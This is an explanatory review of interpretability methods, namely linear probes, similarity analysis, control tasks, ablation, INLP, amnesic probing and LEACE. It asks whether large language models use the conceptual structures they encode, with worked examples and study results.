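# Do large language models use the conceptual structures they encode? What causal interventions show

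## What it means for a language model to encode a concept and to use it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, have found recognisable information in these numbers, from grammatical categories to the positions of cities. They have also found that this information is organised, with orderly relations between related concepts.

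Earlier work had identified structured conceptual representations inside models without settling whether the models rely on them when they reason. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take up this question in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. The question matters because anyone who wants to explain or correct a model's answer needs to know which part of the internal state produced it.

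### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models use the transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present its operation as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector for each token, that is, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text: a head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, combines their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately,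 responding to patterns in the vector and adding more numbers in turn. For a single layer:

vector after the layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation, or internal state. Later layers work only from the residual stream, so a researcher can pause a run, subtract or overwrite part of the vector, and let the remaining layers continue from the altered state. Most experiments that test whether a model uses a concept depend on this kind of intervention.

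After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, to give probabilities that add up to one. Experimenters often track the logarithm of a probability, or log-probability, because it measures proportional change. For example, a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both lower the natural logarithm by about 0.69.

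### Concepts as directions, and the structure among them

An activation is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. The idea that meaning has a geometry in such a space is older than the transformer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts the best-known example, from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learned one vector per word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen", so it can be treated as a direction for gender. Unlike Word2Vec, which gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution, a transformer produces activations that change with the surrounding text. Directions can still represent concepts in a transformer,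 and projecting an activation onto a concept's direction gives a number that indicates how far the concept applies.

Some concepts, such as a position on a map, need more than one axis, and those axes span a subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, any activation h splits exactly into Ph, the part inside the subspace, and h − Ph, the remainder. An experimenter can change either part without changing the other. The subspace may be small. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) traced the rule that determines which language a model should answer in to 92 of its 4,096 dimensions. Copying only those 92 from one run to another recovered 40.5% of the model's performance, while copying the other 4,004 recovered 1.0%. Translation itself may still occupy many more dimensions than the choice of language does.

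A model can also encode more concepts than its space has dimensions. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined a transformer that other researchers had trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, and found a direction for each of 4,516 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap, which is known as superposition. Editing one concept therefore tends to disturb the reading of others.

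Xu and colleagues gave models a reverse-dictionary task, in which the prompt supplies a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and the model has to produce the word "moon". The internal state that leads to "moon" is a vector representing that one concept. Conceptual structure is how the vectors for different concepts, such as moon, star and lamp, lie relative to one another, including whether moon is closer to star than to lamp and by how much. This structure can stay the same even when the vectors change. Rotating all the vectors together, for example, changes them but preserves the distances between them. Researchers who study structure therefore compare tables of pairwise similarities as well as the vectors themselves. Using a database of 1,854 object concepts, Xu and colleagues found that these tables agreed more closely across different prompts as the number of worked examples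 in each prompt rose from one to 24.

Structure can also consist of roles. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text did not state, such as how Alice is related to Carol. Their interventions suggest that the models represent the family tree independently of the names and attach each name to a place in it.

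### A map inside the model and a question about a route

Geography is a convenient example because the true map is known. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared models' representations of city and country names with real locations and found limited geographic information, with the larger models doing best. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reported individual neurons that respond to location. It also cited earlier work that had recovered rough relative coordinates using only statistics of which words occur together in text. A model could therefore encode a map as a by-product of learning these statistics, whether or not it uses the map in later computation.

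Suppose a model's activations encode the latitudes of Italian cities, and someone asks it, "Driving from Naples to Milan, do you reach Rome or Florence first?" The model answers "Rome". It may have compared latitudes, since Rome lies at about 42° north and Florence at about 44°. Or it may have learned from travel writing that itineraries from Naples mention Rome before Florence. In both cases, the answer is the same and the activations encode latitude.

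Saying that this model "has a map of Italy" could mean any of four things. The weakest is that its activations contain enough information to recover each city's latitude. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the activations.

The claim that the model needs the information goes further. Ablation can help test it by removing the latitude subspace during a run. If the model does need the information, its answers about routes should get worse, but not its answers about Italian grammar.

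A still more demanding claim is that changing the information changes the output as the concept predicts, because the experimenter must name the new answer in advance. Suppose a model is asked whether Rome or Florence is farther south, and Rome's encoded latitude is replaced with that of Bologna, which lies north of Florence. If the model orders the cities by latitude, it should now answer "Florence". The standard test is activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. The edit must change only the concept being tested. *More than Correlation* (2023), an early attempt to test whether models' city representations are causal, noted that a city's name can imply demographics and economic growth as well as location, so an edit meant to change latitude could change those too.

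Finally, the model may use the same information across tasks. If so, the edit to Rome's latitude should also shift the model's answer when it is asked which city has the longer midsummer day. To test this, researchers have to repeat the interventions on tasks they did not use to locate the representation.

The Manhattan taxi model is a real counterpart of the example, and a fairly favourable one. Beckmann and colleagues could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the model's next move fitted the new position in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though this is a lenient standard. They also found a separate "goal compass" that encodes the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but largely lost the ability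 to reach distant goals. The model therefore uses its map and its compass for different purposes, and a claim that it "uses its map" is incomplete unless it specifies the purpose. The model shows that such use can arise, but because it was trained only on routes, it provides little evidence of how often this happens in models of ordinary text.

The evidence for spatial concepts is patchier. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that probes could predict at most about 40% of the variation in spatial variables inside language models. Patching did push outputs towards the altered spatial layout, which supports the claim that the information affects the output. But the spatial information was "weakly integrated into decision-making", and it did not persist or form a single code across tasks. A model may also track its position without using a map. *Cognitive Maps in Language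 Models* (2025) found that one path-planning model had combined its past movements into a self-sufficient state by the eighth layer. Erasing the record of those movements after that point did not hurt performance on the harder tasks. Other models in the study seemed to compute position step by step, without a stable map.

### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists recognized much earlier that information can be decoded from a neuron even if the rest of the brain doesn't use it. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) imagine two neurons in a brain area that handles visual motion. Both respond identically to every stimulus, but one has no axon, the fibre along which a neuron sends its signal to others. An experimenter with an electrode can decode motion equally well from either. deCharms and Zador write that if the neuron without an axon represents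 anything, it does so "only for the experimentalist because no one else is 'listening.'"

Later layers of a transformer receive the whole residual stream, but their weights may barely respond to a given direction in it. A concept encoded along that direction is then inert, meaning that a probe can decode it but it has little or no effect on the model's response.

deCharms and Zador add two further cases that bear on what an intervention can show. A neuron may carry detailed information about sound, yet during sleep its signal may do nothing except trigger a startle at loud noises. What the animal uses therefore depends on what it is doing, and the same caution applies to a model that has passed a test on one task only. The other case is a pacemaker neuron that fires at a constant ten beats a second to keep a circuit synchronised. Silence it and the circuit fails, although its firing carries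 no information about either input or output. An ablation that ruins a model's answers could likewise have removed something the computation needs but which represents nothing about latitude.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a state carries from information that is useful, information in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. They class linear decoding and comparisons of similarity tables as evidence of potential use. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they had in mind and which one they published on. Some had a more demanding notion in mind than the one they published on, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal, but it suggests how "representation" can come to imply more than an experiment has shown.

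Brain researchers can seldom alter a signal very precisely. In artificial networks, recording and intervening are limited mainly by the computation required, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical distinction between encoding a concept and using it into tests for language models. Harding divides the model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into output. By Harding's criteria, the activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent it.

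If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations with low error on unseen inputs, the activations carry information about that property. The probe's error gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations so that the property is harder for every plausible probe to predict, while predictions of other properties stay roughly the same, and then checks whether the model's output degrades "in an expected way".

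The way a model's output changes when information is removed can show whether the model was using that information. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" by assigning 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural leaves the two at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was", the output may be worse, but the verb is still singular, so the intervention has evidently disturbed something else.

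An internal state represents a property, rather than merely correlating with it, only if it can misrepresent that property. Harding imagines BERT, an early transformer, rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would push the activation towards "noun", hold other properties fixed, and check whether BERT's judgment improves. Similarly, if a model sends a driver to Florence first because it places Rome too far north, correcting the latitude should lead it to give the right answer.

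These criteria test whether the information is present, whether the model needs it and, through the corrective edit, whether changing it has predictable effects. They do not test whether the model uses the information across tasks, because Harding defines representation relative to one stipulated task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account should avoid such relativity. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The objection to relativity is weaker when the question is about use, since what a system uses can change with the task, as it does for the sleeping animal. The requirement that an edit leave other properties unchanged raises a more practical difficulty. No experiment can check every property, and a perfectly clean edit may not exist where concepts overlap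 as heavily as Manhattan's intersections do. Harding accepts this and treats support for a representational claim as a matter of degree.

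## What a successful probe shows

Most claims that a language model encodes a concept rest on one of two methods. A probe predicts the concept from the model's activations, while representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activations with a reference pattern. Neither method alters the model's computation, so neither can show that the model's output depends on the encoded concept.

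### How a linear probe works

The search for a world map in the Llama-2 models, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, followed a typical procedure. The researchers collected 39,585 place names with known coordinates. They ran each name through a model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, once for every layer. They then set some names aside for testing and used the rest to fit a matrix of weights, W, that turns an activation into a latitude and a longitude. If A holds the activations, one row per place, and Y holds the true coordinates, the best W is the one that minimises

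‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training names. This method is called ridge regression, and the researchers chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by cross-validation.

The probe is scored on names left out of its training. For a quantity such as latitude, the score is usually R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, raised the world score only to 0.93, so the linear probe recovered nearly as much as the flexible one.

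To predict a categorical property such as part of speech, the probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the activation and A and b are now the probe's weights. This gives a probability for each category, and the score is the share of test words for which the most probable category is correct. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that this score means little without a comparison, because probes can decode a good deal even from a network with random weights.

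### Comparing patterns of distances

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method of the same name in neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computer model should correspond to which neuron. The method avoids this problem by comparing the relations within one system with the relations within the other, so the two systems can differ greatly in size.

The researcher records one activation per concept and fills a square table with the distances between every pair of concepts. The distance is commonly 1 minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A second table holds reference distances for the same concepts, perhaps from people's judgments of similarity. The score is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.

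Suppose the model's distances are 0.2 for moon and star, 0.5 for star and lamp, and 0.6 for moon and lamp, and people rate the dissimilarity of the same pairs as 2, 5 and 6. Both sets put the pairs in the same order, so the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, is 1. Three pairs would match in order by chance one time in six, but a chance match is much less likely with the roughly 1.7 million pairs formed by the 1,854 object concepts in the database that Xu and colleagues used.

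Researchers have read out several kinds of structure with these methods:

- **Object concepts:** Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used distances in LLaMA3-70B to sort objects into human-labelled categories with 90.6% accuracy.
- **Maps:** Linear probes recovered the coordinates of places from Llama-2, as described above.
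- **Timelines:** *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) traced the release dates of songs, films and books, from 1950 to 2020, along a curve in Llama 2-7b.
- **Board states:** *Emergent World Representations* (2022) recovered the position of the discs from a transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello.

Similarity analysis can be done without training any weights, so there is little risk that the method itself learns the answer. But two similarity tables can still match because of a single broad distinction. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared models with people who had picked the odd word out of a set, and traced the agreement to concreteness, which separates words like "hammer" from words like "justice". If people and models both separate concrete words from abstract ones, their tables will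 correlate even if they disagree about how similar the words within each group are.

A correlation between conceptual structure and performance does not show that a model uses that structure either. Xu and colleagues found that the more closely a model's conceptual structure resembled LLaMA3-70B's, the better the model did on various understanding and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.83). But larger, better-trained models could have both tidier structure and better answers without one causing the other. The 2025 paper itself includes the caveat that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation".

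### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model. If an activation still identifies the word that produced it, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. It will then score well whether or not the activation represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. "Dog" might draw "adverb", and it would then count as an adverb wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and defined

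selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe scored slightly higher on the real tags, but it could have reached that score largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

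Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model encodes something. Probes for parts of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may just be because probes can identify individual words more easily there.

Researchers still use control tasks, which can give very clean results. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on shuffled labels for several artificial tasks, one of which requires a network to track whether a running count is odd or even. On that task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Memorisation can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

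However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that activations cannot already encode the random labels. A control tag depends only on the word, so activations that record word identity contain what the probe needs to learn the tag. Low selectivity may therefore reflect a property of the model as well as the capacity of the probe. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences.

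The world map raises a similar worry. Suppose Llama-2 encoded only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could use each country's latitude and longitude as the weights on its direction, which would put every place near the middle of its country. The resulting map would look impressive, but its geometry would have come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

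To test for this, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had never seen the country. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude, but they could not rule out a hierarchy of regional labels.

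### When the information is there but idle

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task.

The training task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues started with 392,702 sentence pairs and kept 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained identical networks on equally large random samples of the ordinary data.

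They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict tense, subject number and object number for new sentences in which these features did vary. The probes' test sentences did not reuse the words that signalled the answer in their training sentences, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words. Each cell below gives the probe's accuracy (%) for the network trained on ordinary data, then for the network trained on the control data. Chance is 50%.

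| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent network, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Recurrent network, maximum state | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The control networks' scores are 0.8 points lower on average, but higher in two of the twelve comparisons. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the networks for which tense was useful from those for which it wasn't, though the ordinary networks may still have used it.

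Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's tense score on the simplest network fell from about 84% to 60%. The probe still found no more tense information in networks that could have used it. It scored 61.3% on networks trained on ordinary data and 61.4% on networks trained on the control data.

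Software picked out the past-tense pairs, and its labels agreed with the probing benchmark's in only 89% of cases, so some pairs may have differed in tense. A second experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still predict from the network's state, well above chance, whether a string contained a c.

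Training leaves such information in place because it adjusts a network's weights only where the adjustment improves the output, and removing an unused property brings no improvement while the network has room for it. When Ravichander and colleagues shrank the network in the string experiment, the probe became worse at detecting the letter c, while accuracy on the task held steady. A network may also encode an unused property along with a useful one. The word "walked" indicates both what happened and when, and a network that uses the first will probably encode the second too. In a transformer, each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

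Language models have another reason to carry information they may never use. When a model reads "Florence", the text could go on to discuss the city's location, museums or football club, and training rewards the model for carrying information that would help it predict any of these continuations. In the Llama-2 experiments, asking the model for a place's coordinates made little or no difference to how well a probe could read them. The model may therefore use the latitude it encodes in some contexts but not in others.

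Recent language models also fail to use information they encode. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from several candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

### Predicting activations from properties

High accuracy also doesn't show how much of the activation a property accounts for, or whether the probe is detecting a correlated property instead. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address both problems by reversing the direction of prediction. Their "encoding probe" uses ridge regression to reconstruct the model's activation from known properties of a word.

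For BERT, they described each word by its grammatical role, its position in the sentence, and a standard word vector representing its identity and meaning. They fitted one regression with all these features and others that each left out one group, then compared the unexplained variance (1 − R² on unseen data). Suppose, for example, that the full set leaves 60% of the variance unexplained and that leaving out grammar raises this to 63%. Grammar then explains three percentage points of the variance that the remaining features, including the word vector, do not.

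Many words nearly always play the same grammatical role, so an ordinary probe for grammar may only be detecting which words are present. Removing grammatical information from BERT always did some damage, though less than removing the word vectors, so that information is not just a by-product of word identity.

The results of the two kinds of probe differed most in a speech model that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline from the model's top layers. In the encoding probe, speech sounds explained almost none of the variance in those layers, while speaker identity explained nearly as much as the full set of features.

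The encoding probe is still correlational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Variance measures how much an activation changes with a property, which need not match how much that change affects later layers. The result also depends on which features the researchers include and how richly they describe them. Determining whether the model uses a property requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes the property from the activations. A probe's weights don't show which features matter either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found an overlap of only about 12% between the features most aligned with a truth probe and those that most affected the model's behaviour.

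### What probing does establish

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. If the concern is privacy, it is enough to know that someone could recover a speaker's identity from stored activations. Similarly, an engineer building another system on a model's activations needs to know what they contain. Belinkov also defends relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, if the study has suitable controls.

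A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Later layers cannot use information that is absent from everything they receive, so when a well-conducted probe fails, that is evidence against both encoding and use. However, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more training data, so a flexible probe may fail because it had too few examples.

A probe's failure supports only a narrow conclusion, as the Othello model shows. *Emergent World Representations* reported that non-linear probes could read the board but linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed that a linear probe for black, white and empty squares levelled off at about 75% accuracy. When they relabelled the discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or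 the opponent, a linear probe reached 99.6%. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe cannot make that switch. The earlier failure was good evidence against a linear code for black and white, but it left open other linear codes for the board.

A probe may also miss information that matters in the activations it is trained on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. The activations may have carried an intermediate result that later layers used to compute the count, and a probe trained to find the count itself would have missed that result.

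## Removing a representation to test whether the model needs it

A model needs a representation for a task if it does the task worse when that representation is removed. Researchers call this necessity, and they usually test it by removing the representation, which is called ablation. A drop in performance counts as evidence of necessity only if removing something else of similar size does less harm.

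When a concept lies along a single direction, ablation takes one line of arithmetic. If h is the activation and w is a vector of length 1 along the concept's direction, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The dot product h·w measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much of w. For example, if h = (5, 5) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w = 7 and h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and w is zero, so a probe that relies on w gives the same prediction for every input. To ablate a whole subspace, the experimenter subtracts Ph, the part of the activation that lies in that subspace.

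### Iterative nullspace projection

Removing one direction seldom removes the concept, because other directions can carry it too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repeating the removal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation. (A probe for several categories has one direction per category, and all of them go.)
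3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common category.

The method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) because the vectors that a probe maps to zero make up the probe's nullspace. It produces a single matrix that removes all the collected directions, and an experimenter can apply this matrix while the model runs.

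Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on a set of word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use what INLP leaves behind.

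### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic use of INLP to test what information a language model needs. They erased six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from the final layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

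Deleting hundreds of directions would probably harm any model, whatever the directions encoded, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Accuracies below are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common label) | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
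| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence that BERT needs a property is clearest for the two part-of-speech properties. It is much weaker for grammatical relations, because the random removal did nearly as much damage as the targeted one. Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but erasing them very slightly improved BERT's predictions. BERT may use phrase boundaries only before the final layer, since erasing them from the middle layers did some harm in a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted.

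Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was about 0.09, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a model may not need a property that can be decoded from it.

BERT's errors also changed to fit the property removed, as Harding's criteria require. With the target word hidden, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, while it was 83.5% after random removal. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Out of 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT put a noun or verb in 200 before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. General damage to the model would be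 less likely to cause this kind of mistake.

### Why removing the probe's direction is not enough

Many researchers skip the repetition and delete only the direction their probe found. They take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model depends on the concept, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not. *Refit the Probe* tested whether the deletion removes the concept from the layer, as both conclusions assume.

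The experiments used small networks, most with four layers and 128 dimensions, trained on formal tasks: tracking whether a running count is odd or even (parity), tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and composing permutations. The networks included transformers and Mamba models, which update a running state instead of using attention. After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on the altered activations could still decode the concept. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a transformer on the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a Mamba model on parity.

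A toy example explains how this can happen. Let y be 0 or 1, and suppose that a layer stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first number has the direction w = (1, 0), and deleting that direction gives

h′ = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y)

The original probe is now useless, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model's later layers use the first number, performance collapses even though y is still in the layer. If they use the second, performance stays the same even though the model depends on y completely.

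A performance drop near zero is more misleading than a collapse about whether a model uses a concept. A collapse at least indicates that later layers depend on the deleted direction, though it does not establish that the model would fail without y, because y was still present.

*Refit the Probe* therefore used INLP to remove as much of the concept as a linear probe could find. It reported the damage as a relative drop:

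relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (original accuracy − chance)

A relative drop of 1 means that the model is just guessing. The study fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, on parity. Erasing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions caused relative drops of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused drops of 0.024 and 0.013. Deleting only the probe's direction in Mamba had caused a drop of just 0.02%, which would have made the representation look unused.

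A second control tested whether deleting any high-variance direction would do harm. The study deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of the variance along the probe's direction, and the relative drop never exceeded 0.004. Comparing variances also helped explain some of the misleading zeros. The parity direction in Mamba-130M carried no more variance than an average random direction, so deleting it barely changed the activations.

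The layer where a probe performs best may be a poor place to test whether the model needs the representation. On the bracket task, Mamba-130M's probe peaked at 99.0% in the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction there reduced performance by 0.7%, compared with 46.3% four layers earlier. This comparison measures how sensitive the model is to losing one direction, since the study did not fully erase the representation at every layer.

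The evidence is strongest for parity. On the bracket task, deleting 256 random dimensions lowered Pythia-160M's performance by 0.42, which makes the 0.92 drop from targeted erasure harder to interpret. The parity erasures were often incomplete, though. Across the pretrained models, only four of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. The damage also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia-160M on parity. These are small models fine-tuned for artificial tasks with a single exact answer, so the size of the effect may be quite different for concepts in ordinary text.

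In one run, INLP removed 23 directions from one layer of a four-layer Mamba model, after which a newly trained probe recovered parity with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model's own accuracy on parity did not drop, so it did not need the linear representation at that layer. It could still have used a non-linear representation of parity, which INLP would have missed.

### Damage to other information

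Erasing a concept may also remove other information that the model needs. This is a particular concern with INLP because it deletes so many directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP and with two methods that delete far fewer directions.

Both alternatives start from the average activation for each category. If every category has the same average, no linear probe can tell the categories apart, so removing the differences between the averages is enough. In the example h = (y, y), the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which differ along the diagonal. Projecting out the diagonal removes both copies of y at once. Mean projection projects out the differences between the averages in this way. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that also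 finds the smallest change to the activations that removes all the linear information.

INLP deleted 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE deleted 41, 45 and 12. Each cell below shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy (%) after the targeted erasure, followed by its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure.

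| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, including the 45-type part of speech, for which Elazar and colleagues had found a large effect. INLP depends on random starting points, and this time it had to remove 180 more directions. With the other two methods, targeted erasure always did more harm than random deletion. There is therefore still evidence that BERT needs these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowers performance by about 4 points with LEACE, compared with 21 with INLP and 32 in the original study.

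The method can also change where a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. INLP cut the number of independent dimensions by 360, compared with 17 for LEACE.

These results also qualify *Refit the Probe*, whose finding that one direction is not enough applies to directions chosen by a probe. For a property with two values, such as parity, LEACE needs to remove only one direction to keep any linear probe from detecting it. *Refit the Probe* used INLP throughout, so it is unclear how much of the 0.71 and 0.89 would remain if fewer directions were removed. The random subspaces show that deleting 256 arbitrary dimensions does little harm, but not whether the targeted dimensions also held information correlated with parity.

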